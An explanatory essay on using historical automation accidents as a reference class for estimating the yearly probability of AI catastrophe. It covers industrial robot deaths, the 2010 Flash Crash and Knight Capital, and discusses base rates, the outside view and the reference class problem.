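# Historical Automation Accidents as a Reference Class for Estimating AI Catastrophe

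## What a base rate from automation accidents is

Automation accidents are accidents in which a machine that works without moment-to-moment human control kills or injures people, destroys property, or loses money. Industrial robots have crushed factory workers, trading algorithms have made share prices fall sharply within minutes, autopilots have contributed to aircraft and car crashes, and air defence systems have fired on friendly planes. Investigators, regulators and companies have recorded such events for decades. Some people use these records as a starting point for estimating the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They count the accidents, divide by the amount of use, and consider what the resulting frequency implies for AI. Others reply that the AI systems people worry about work so differently that the old frequencies are a poor guide to them, or no guide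 at all. Much of the disagreement is about which events to count and what to divide by.

### Car insurance as a worked case

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, per unit of exposure. The reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and for accidents, exposure is the amount of use in which one could have happened. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for an unfamiliar driver takes similar drivers as the reference class and divides their number of claims by their exposure. Motor insurers usually measure exposure in car years (one car insured for one year). A textbook of the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), a professional body for actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 814 claims over 32,458 car years, which is a base rate of 25.08 claims per 1,000 car years. The insurer couldn't tell from the 814 claims alone whether claims were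 frequent, because that also depends on the number of car years.

Severity is the harm one event does, measured in deaths or money. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a US nonprofit that compiles insurance statistics, publishes both the frequency and the severity of claims. Its *Collision coverage* (2025), which covers recent cars, pickups and SUVs, reports averages of 5.9 claims per 100 vehicle years and $10,267 per claim. Multiplying the two gives about $606 per vehicle per year. HLDI's own figure is $604, and rounding could explain the difference.

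But an average doesn't show how losses are distributed. HLDI's other *Collision coverage* sheet (2025) sorts 2024 claims by size. Claims under $5,000 make up about half of all claims and 15.4% of the dollars paid, while claims of $25,000 or more make up 5.2% of claims and 23.8% of the dollars. People studying catastrophes are interested in the largest losses in a distribution like this one, where there are the fewest cases.

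Claim frequency and average claim size both depend on the reference class. Small sports cars have 52% of the average claim frequency and small four-door cars have 133%, or roughly 3.1 and 7.8 claims per 100 vehicle years. But a claim on a small sports car costs about $26,000, against $8,900 for the four-door, so the sports car is more expensive to insure over a year even though it has fewer claims.

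### The quantity to estimate

An AI catastrophe here means an unintended AI failure that kills at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, or permanently removes human control. This excludes the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Human extinction is a stricter case. The goal is to estimate the probability that at least one such catastrophe happens in a given year.

A precise rate for ordinary AI accidents is not enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian does real harm, but the harm is many orders of magnitude below the threshold for a catastrophe. To estimate the catastrophe rate, an estimator also needs to know what fraction of accidents grow that large, or has to argue that catastrophes arise in some other way.

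The step from a base rate to a yearly probability is short. If events arrive independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, and a year contains E units of exposure, the probability of at least one event in that year is

P = 1 − e^(−λE).

For one average car in HLDI's figures, λ is 0.059 and E is 1, so P is 5.7%, almost the same as the rate. For a fleet of 100 such cars, P is 99.7% because the fleet does more driving, although each car is no more dangerous. Likewise, while P is small, doubling the use of an AI system nearly doubles the yearly probability of an accident, so an estimator needs a forecast of exposure as well as a base rate.

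A yearly rate describes some hazards poorly. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects historical frequencies as starting points for estimating the risk from superhuman AI. It separates yearly risks from risks per event, such as the chance that a particular invention ever causes extinction. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 4.9% over fifty years. A danger concentrated in the moment when someone first builds a superhuman system does not accumulate this way. Spreading it evenly over the years would understate the risk in the year the system is built and overstate it in the others.

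The machines differ too. Most of the historical record concerns programmed automation, meaning systems whose responses engineers wrote or specified. A welding robot, for example, makes the movements set out in its program. A goal-directed learned system learns its behaviour in training and chooses its own steps towards an objective. An AI agent is a system of this kind that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. Trading algorithms and driverless cars lie between the two categories. A trading algorithm is built to make a profit, and some firms train theirs on market data, but engineers usually fix what it may trade and how much. A driverless car learns from examples to recognise a cyclist and picks its own path through traffic, but a passenger chooses the destination and engineers build in the rules of the road. People disagree about whether goal-directed learned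 systems differ enough to make the older rates useless.

### The outside view

The case for starting from frequencies comes from the psychology of forecasting. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view, in which the forecaster reasons from the plan and the details of the case at hand. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside at first and looks at how similar cases turned out.

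The standard illustration is one of Daniel Kahneman's own failures, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later. Fox already knew this history when he wrote down his own estimate, which fell within the team's optimistic range, but he did not connect the two until Kahneman asked.

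Kahneman calls the match between eight years and Fox's range a fluke and doesn't treat it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives the forecaster a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts. For example, someone guessing the height of a New York woman should start with the average for women in the city, and raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

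Planners now do this routinely. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the actual results of comparable projects. *The outside view* (Collins) reports that forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. It also reports that decision makers used Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects for the Edinburgh tram and for Crossrail in London.

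Freitas-Groff applies the argument to AI. People are bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and a frequency is a better anchor than a feeling that the event is unlikely. The method often feels wrong to the person using it, so discomfort with using it for AI is not by itself a reason to drop it. This is a sensible argument for starting with a base rate, but a weaker one for keeping the final estimate close to it. The outside view has succeeded in tasks like budgeting a railway, where many comparable projects have finished and the forecaster soon learns the answer, and neither condition holds for an event that has never happened.

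### One case, many classes

Kahneman's condition that the class be well chosen is difficult to meet. The same event fits several classes, and its probability changes with the class chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of it arise both for accounts that define probability as frequency and for most rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

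Roth and Tolbert (2025) state the reference class problem precisely in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. Suppose a case belongs to two classes, A and B, and neither class contains the other. If an event is more frequent in A than in B, the case has two candidate probabilities, and the frequencies alone do not settle which one to use. The paper's example is a rodeo where 99% of attendees failed to pay, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there, and the puzzle is how likely it is that he failed to pay.

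One old piece of advice is to use the most specific class that still has reliable data. This fails immediately for Alfred, because the most specific class contains only him. It fails more gradually for everyone else. Roth and Tolbert describe a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer includes only people identical to Alice in every respect, the class is empty. If it includes people who differ from her, there are many ways to choose which differences to ignore, and they lead to different death rates.

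Alice's problem is worse for an AI agent that helps run a power grid. The agent is commercial software, a control system in a dangerous industry, a new invention and a learned system, and the accident rates of those classes have little to do with one another. The probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the reference classes in Freitas-Groff's collection. Critics call this reference class tennis, because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This does help two people find where they disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

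Insurers can live with the reference class problem because they make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert show that when two statistical models disagree about a large share of cases, one can check the outcomes of those cases to refute and improve at least one of the models. This requires many outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe, so anyone estimating its probability is in the same position as the person guessing about Alfred.

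Using a base rate also requires a judgment about exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new case with any past case would not change the expected frequency. Insurers assume this of drivers with similar ages, cars and addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a past frequency is a good guide only to the extent that the process behind the old events resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is strong for coin tosses, weaker for car accidents and weaker still for geopolitical events. In their view, human extinction from AI is so far along this range that it has no reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws a similar boundary in *The Outside View's Domain*. He argues that forecasting from past cases worked for Kahneman's textbook because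 every team that writes one meets the same sort of delays, and he sees no reason to trust it across processes with very different internal causes. People who disagree about nearly everything else concerning AI risk can thus agree on this test, though they disagree about whether AI passes it.

### Four questions for any accident record

A historical accident rate has to be sound before the question of exchangeability arises. Its soundness depends on knowing what counted as an event, how much exposure there was, how complete the reporting was, and what limited the damage. Missing information on any of these makes the rate unreliable. Road accidents illustrate the problem, even though governments and insurers track them about as closely as any accidents.

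A base rate depends on what counts as an event. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 6,138,359 police-reported crashes in 2023. Of these, 37,654 killed someone, 1,697,252 injured someone without killing anyone, and 4,403,453 damaged only property. The rate for all crashes is therefore 163 times the rate for fatal crashes, for the same roads, drivers and year. Someone who compares a count of deaths by robot with a count of all incidents involving AI could mistake a difference in definitions for a hundredfold change in danger. Near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but were stopped or did no harm, make comparison harder still because only some records include them.

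Errors in measuring exposure are harder to notice. In HLDI's *Property damage liability coverage* (2025), small sports cars have about a third of the average rate of claims per vehicle year for damage to other people's property. HLDI attributes the low rates of sports cars to their lower mileage. If the rate were measured per mile, the advantage of small sports cars would shrink, and it would disappear if they covered a third of the average distance. The choice of unit matters for machines too. A robot that works all year behind a fence builds up a full robot-year of exposure, but it can hit someone only while a person is inside the fence, perhaps for a few hours that year. If nobody recorded the exposure, the estimator can't calculate a rate from a list of accidents.

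Some accidents are also never recorded. In a survey completed in 2010, NHTSA asked people about 2,299 crashes and estimated, after weighting the answers, that about 30% of crashes are not reported to the police. A similar survey in 1981 had put the share at 47%. Correcting for unreported crashes means multiplying the reported count by about 1.4 at the 2010 rate, or about 1.9 at the 1981 rate. If both estimates are right, reported crashes would have risen by about a third between the surveys even if the actual number of crashes had stayed the same.

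Fatal and serious crashes are reported to the police more often than minor ones. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists reasons why crashes go unrecorded: the drivers settle privately, only one vehicle is involved, the damage falls below the legal minimum for a report, or nobody seems hurt at the time. Incomplete reporting therefore makes accidents look rarer and, on average, more severe than they are. If an estimator multiplies the number of accidents by the share that are severe, these two errors may partly cancel, but the estimator can't tell without knowing how complete the record is.

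The limits on damage are the easiest to overlook, because accident records seldom list them. Collision insurance pays only for damage to the insured car, so the car's value roughly caps the claim, whatever other damage the crash does. No number of these claims would show how much a crash can cost when a car hits a fuel tanker in a tunnel. In automation, the limits are physical barriers, rules that halt trading, pilots who take back the controls, and officers who disbelieve an alarm. An estimator who applies the severity of past accidents to a new system is assuming that something equally effective will limit the damage.

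## Deaths caused by industrial robots

Industrial robots kill one or two workers a year in the United States. Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace hazards, searched national records and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017 (*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023). Most of the machines involved are clear examples of programmed automation, in which an arm fixed to the floor repeats the same movements all day, usually behind a fence.

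### The first deaths

The first known US death caused by an industrial robot happened in a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for half an hour.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) gives a much fuller account of a death in Michigan in July 1984. The robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank to cool and fed them into a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood around the robot, but it left gaps of 32 and 19 inches beside the machines. The operator was 34 years old, with 15 years of experience in die casting and a week of training on the robot. He went in while the robot was running, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The rear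 of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its controller was still driving it to complete the programmed movement. A worker at the next machine heard the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes before coming to check. Colleagues could not move the robot with its hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing freed the man with a controller from another robot. He died five days later.

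The robot followed its program, which had no provision for a person in the way, and nothing in this account suggests a malfunction. The company had installed the pole as a safety device to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Sanderson and colleagues compare the case with four deaths in Japan and find the same pattern in all five: an experienced worker went in to fix a problem and got past a safety measure, and the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed them against other equipment.

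The early record was also incomplete. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a bulletin from the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, called the Michigan case the country's first documented robot death. It missed the 1979 death, even though the country had only a few thousand robots at the time.

### Layne's count

Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, news reports, government investigations and other documents. The census has no separate code for robots, so he looked for keywords in the written description of each death. His list included "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", as well as "lifting arm" combined with terms such as "die cast". He then read every match. He would count a death if a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine or if someone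 fell while repairing a robot, but not if the description mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual job.

Of the 41 deaths that remained, 34 (83%) involved stationary robots. In 32 cases (78%) the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power, and 24 people (59%) died during maintenance. The kind of maintenance was described for 17 of those 24 deaths, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring a person inside the fence when the robot has stopped for a reason the person may not yet understand.

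The maintenance share is a minimum, because some descriptions may have left maintenance out. Descriptions mentioned it in 42% of the deaths before 2005 and 73% of those after, but part of that rise may be due to the census giving its coders much more space for text from 2011. Layne thinks the total of 41 deaths is probably also too low, because some descriptions gave little detail and his list of search terms left out words such as "manipulator".

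The same agency had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992–2015 (NIOSH, 2017). Layne counted 20 fewer over a period two years longer. According to a set of NIOSH slides, the 61 came from a keyword search of the same census and from "unpublished analyses". NIOSH now uses the lower number, which appears in Carr (2023), in *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries*, and on the agency's current web page, *Robotics in the Workplace*. Layne doesn't mention the 61, and NIOSH does not appear to have published a reason for the change.

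The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that Layne rejected cases that the earlier search had included. Keyword searches pick up many irrelevant cases. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda et al., 2026) reports that a search of an insurance database found 2,399 possible robot injuries, of which 1,076 remained after three reviewers had read each one. The public accident database of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, has the same problem. A search for "Robot" in its *Accident Search Results* returns a 2023 case titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". Whatever the reason, two counts by the same agency from the same source differ by about half. Few accident records cover an event as clear as a death at work, so anyone making estimates from other records should expect at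 least as much disagreement.

### Deaths per robot-year

Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% Poisson interval, which covers only chance variation, is 1.1 to 2.1 a year. The higher NIOSH count is equivalent to 2.5 a year, which is outside that interval, so the uncertainty about which deaths to count is larger than the uncertainty from the small number of deaths.

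Calculating a base rate from this requires the number of robots in use, and the published figures have gaps. The CDC bulletin put the US total at about 6,200 in 1982. A Mail & Guardian article on a United Nations survey gives 103,515 for 2003. *World Robotics 2013* (2013), a summary from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's main statistical body, gives 184,679 for North America in 2011 and 197,962 in 2012. RoboticsTomorrow's *Record 293,000 Robots In United States’ Factories* (2020) reports the federation's 2019 figure for the United States alone. Linear interpolation between these figures gives about 3.5 million robot-years for Layne's period, or 1.2 deaths per 100,000 robot-years.

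| Period | Deaths (Layne) | Estimated robot-years | Deaths per 100,000 robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 7 | 380,000 | 1.8 |
| 1998–2002 | 9 | 450,000 | 2.0 |
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 620,000 | 1.5 |
| 2008–2012 | 7 | 880,000 | 0.8 |
| 2013–2017 | 9 | 1,190,000 | 0.8 |
| 1992–2017 | 41 | 3,520,000 | 1.2 |

Chance variation alone gives the overall rate a range of 0.8 to 1.6. The exposure figures add further error. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Database data availability WR 2024* (2024), US data from before 2011 include Canada and Mexico. Those two countries took about 15% of North American shipments in 2012, and removing a similar share from the stock would raise the rate to about 1.3. The federation also assumes that a robot works for 12 years, but a pilot study suggested that the figure might be 15, which would mean more robots in use and a rate closer to 1.0.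 Using the 61 deaths instead of the 41 has a larger effect than either correction and gives a rate of about 2.0 for 1992–2015.

The death rate per robot fell over time. The number of deaths in each period stayed between 7 and 9 while the number of robots grew several times over. There were 16 deaths in roughly 830,000 robot-years up to 2002, and 16 in about 2.1 million robot-years from 2008 onwards. If the rate had been constant, the chance of so large a share of these deaths falling in the earlier period would be less than 1%. The true fall may be steeper, since more cases from the 1990s were probably missed because their descriptions were short.

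Multiplying the death rate for 1998–2002 by the robot-years of 2013–2017 would have predicted 24 deaths, but Layne found 9. The formula for a yearly probability assumes a constant rate per unit of exposure, and here the rate more than halved in about fifteen years. In 2017, the director of NIOSH's safety research division similarly said that she expected deaths to rise with the number of robots.

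The fall may have happened because better fencing, standards and training made robots safer. Alternatively, the robot-year may be the wrong unit, because a factory that doubles its robots doesn't necessarily double the hours technicians spend inside the fences. In that case, the danger per hour inside might not have changed. Nobody has recorded those hours nationally, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

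### What limits the damage

Most robot accidents are minor. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 1977 Swedish figure of one accident per 40 robots, or 2,500 per 100,000, which is about two thousand times the US death rate. In Ohio, 85% of the claims that Suresh and colleagues studied involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Six cases of permanent total disability accounted for nearly half of the $8.3 million in costs, and only one claim led to death benefits.

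The worst accident in these records killed one person, or not many more. Layne doesn't report how many accidents killed more than one person, but every fatal case that he or Sanderson and colleagues describe had one victim. This is mainly because a stationary arm can hit only what lies within its reach, and that space rarely holds more than one or two people. Fences keep everyone else out, and an interlocked gate should stop the robot when somebody opens it.

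The main protection for people who have to go inside is to cut the power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart the machine by accident. Layne recommends this for all non-routine work. The alternative is to rely on the robot's own controller to hold it still. EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018), a trade magazine article, reports that OSHA has been reluctant to accept this as equal protection because software errors or electrical interference can defeat it. A locked switch protects people even when the controller fails, and this distinction is also useful outside factories.

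Fences and switches often failed to prevent deaths because workers walked around the fences and left the switches on, but the robots' limited reach still confined the danger to people nearby. Even the worst malfunction of a robot arm can't hurt anyone in the next building, so a million robot-years without a disaster would be evidence of the arm's limited reach rather than of careful programming. At most, such a record puts an upper bound on the frequency of larger accidents with the same kind of machine. Multiplying 1.2 deaths per 100,000 robot-years by some small fraction to estimate the frequency of an event that kills 80 million people would be meaningless, because these robots can't cause such an event. An estimator who wants to use the robot record for AI has to identify what would limit the harm as the arm's length does, and software that can copy itself or act over a network has no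 obvious equivalent.

### Collaborative and mobile robots

Newer robots have fewer of these limits. Collaborative robots work next to people without a fence, and mobile robots, such as automated forklifts, aren't fixed in one place. Seven of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved mobile robots. In one accident, a worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

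The Ohio study has the most recent data on both kinds of robot. Mobile robots account for 64 of its 1,076 claims (6%), compared with seven of the deaths in Layne's study (17%). This difference would fit Layne's observation that automated vehicles can do severe harm because they combine mass with speed, but seven deaths are few and the two samples cover different places and years.

Suresh and colleagues also classify 76% of the claims as collaborative, but this figure is hard to interpret. They applied the label to tasks such as welding, assembly and moving materials, and the data begin in 2001, when few factories had robots designed to work beside people. For 55% of the claims, the description did not make clear whether the robot had a cage. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting parts, which a fence would not have prevented.

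Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, and more serious claims, those involving at least eight days off work, fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, but they did not test this. Their study has no figures for the number of robots in use, so it can't show whether cobots or mobile robots are more dangerous than fenced ones per robot-year. Layne's count of deaths ends in 2017, before much of the growth in cobots and mobile robots. The older kind of accident still happens. OSHA lists one from February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed a worker, who died of chest injuries.

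## Flash crashes and other failures of trading algorithms

A robot arm can hurt only people within its reach, but an accident with a trading algorithm can spread to firms that had nothing to do with the original fault. Each order the algorithm sends can change the price that every other trader sees, and other computers may react within milliseconds. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

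### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000.

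Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that did consider price and time.

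The 9% rule created a feedback loop. Trading volume is a rough guide to how much selling a market can absorb, but it also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells about 2,700 in the next. If this reselling then doubles the volume, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new investor wants to buy.

Many of the first to buy from the fund were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and hold little for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., sold about 2,000 of them. Over those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the fund's algorithm sold faster in response to the volume. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded another 27,000 contracts but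 ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. The fund's algorithm was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the next few minutes, as prices rose.

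Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built pauses into their systems, so that after a sharp price move their staff could check for bad data or unexpected losses. The pauses worked as intended, but some of the staff feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand and could cover only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

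With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes". Market makers post these token offers, far from the real price, only because the rules require them to quote something. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00, and the main indices closed roughly 3% down.

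Each firm's pause protected that firm but removed a buyer from the market, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together. An estimator counting the off switches in this system would have found many, but most of them made the second half of the crash worse. This is an example of what normal accident theorists call tight coupling, a design in which one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in.

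### Disputes over the cause

The large sale that begins the joint report's sequence of events can't be the whole explanation for the crash. The algorithm sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall. Two single-day sales at least as large, one of them by the same fund, had also taken place in the previous twelve months without a comparable crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

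The role of the high-frequency traders is harder to settle. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, it classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. It then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices changed. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before it for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the slower market makers.

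High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group was likely to absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that their regressions reveal causes, since holdings and prices affect each other. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by rushing to trade ahead of everyone else.

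Other researchers explain the crash differently, and Kirilenko and colleagues list several of their accounts. Nanex, a market data firm, argues that the fund's algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely cause. Menkveld and Yueshen dispute this and report that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so that sellers in one market could not reach buyers in the other. Human misconduct may also have played a part. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders contributed.

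These accounts classify the crash differently. If the sale caused it, the crash belongs with other cases in which a person gave a machine bad settings. If the interaction between algorithms caused it, no single machine failed, and testing each one alone would not have revealed the danger. The evidence favours the second account, with the sale as a trigger. The fund's algorithm followed its 9% rule throughout, and the fastest traders behaved on 6 May as they had on 5 May. The robot in the 1984 Michigan accident also followed its program, but the danger was in that one program, where an inspector could have found it.

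### Knight Capital

The accident at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 came from a fault inside one firm. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders from customers into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Power Peg, an old piece of the router's code, had once contained a counter that stopped it from sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, and intended to delete the old code at the same time.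 A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work.

When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag the old way and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. It received 212 ordinary customer orders and kept sending out child orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and owed $3.15 billion of shares in others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

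Knight had several chances to stop this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, and its positions grew to more than three thousand times that amount. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the open but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

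The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule had been in force for just over a year at the time of the accident. The SEC also found that Knight's written description of its controls was inadequate, and that its chief executive's 2012 certificate did not certify what the rule required. But better paperwork alone would not have stopped the orders, because nothing connected the $2 million limit to the router. Anyone estimating how much damage a system could do should therefore check whether its limits can stop it automatically, because a limit that is only written down, or that relies on someone watching a screen, may do nothing in the first 45 minutes.

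### Later cases

Two later events followed the same patterns. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no obvious news to explain it. That was a large move for one of the most heavily traded assets in the world. US agencies investigated jointly and found no single cause. As with the 2010 crash, there is no agreed figure for investors' losses.

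The other case resembles Knight's. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the remainder to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, less than 1% of what it received, when the trader cancelled the order. Swedish shares fell by as much as 8% in about five minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss, and British regulators later fined it £61.6 million. The automatic block and the algorithm's gradual selling both helped limit the loss.

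### How many crashes there have been

Exchanges record every trade, so data on price movements are far more complete than any data on robot injuries, but researchers still have to decide what size of movement counts as a crash. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) examined US share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 movements that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, changed the price by more than 0.8%, and consisted of at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction.

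| What counts as an event | Number, 2006–2011 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| One share moves over 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds | 18,520 | about 3,100 |
| One security trades at least 60% away from its price minutes before | over 300 on 6 May 2010 alone | at least 50 |
| The whole market falls by over 5% in minutes and rebounds | 1 | about 0.2 |

The rate in the first row is about 18,500 times the rate in the last. Both describe US share trading over the same years, and someone could call either "the rate of flash crashes". The rate also depends on the cut-off for duration, since Johnson and colleagues found about ten times as many events lasting 100–200 milliseconds as events lasting 900–1,000. Sudden rises were about as common as falls, so only around half of the 18,520 events were crashes in the ordinary sense.

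The middle row shows a different problem. The formula for a yearly probability assumes that events happen independently, but these 300 collapses all happened within the same 20 minutes. Treating them as 50 independent events a year gives a practically 100% chance of at least one in any given year, while treating them as a single event in six years gives about 15%. Algorithms that react to each other fail in clusters, so an estimator who counts each failure separately will greatly overstate how often bad days occur and understate how bad they are.

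Johnson and colleagues explain their events with a model of crowding. In the model, N traders watch the last m price movements, each recorded simply as up or down, and choose between a limited number of distinct strategies, 2^(m+1). The important quantity is the number of strategies per trader,

η = 2^(m+1) / N.

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders. Traders mostly do different things, so their orders partly cancel out and the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of N. When η is below 1, groups of traders end up using the same strategy and all buy or sell at once, so swings grow in proportion to N. Four times as many traders would then produce swings four times as large, rather than about twice as large. Johnson and colleagues argue that markets cross into this crowded state at timescales below about a second. Humans are too slow to trade at that speed,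 and algorithms have to be simple to be fast, which means a small m and few strategies.

This theory fits the large number of very short events, but the data do not show that crowding caused them. The researchers had no information on who made the trades, and they say that such information may be needed to rule out other explanations. A short duration does not prove that machines were responsible. One large order placed by a person when few offers are available can use up those offers in a few milliseconds and cause the kind of jump the researchers were searching for. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Heckens and Guhr, 2025) studies similar events in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, looks specifically at single large orders of this kind, and describes the causes of the events as still controversial.

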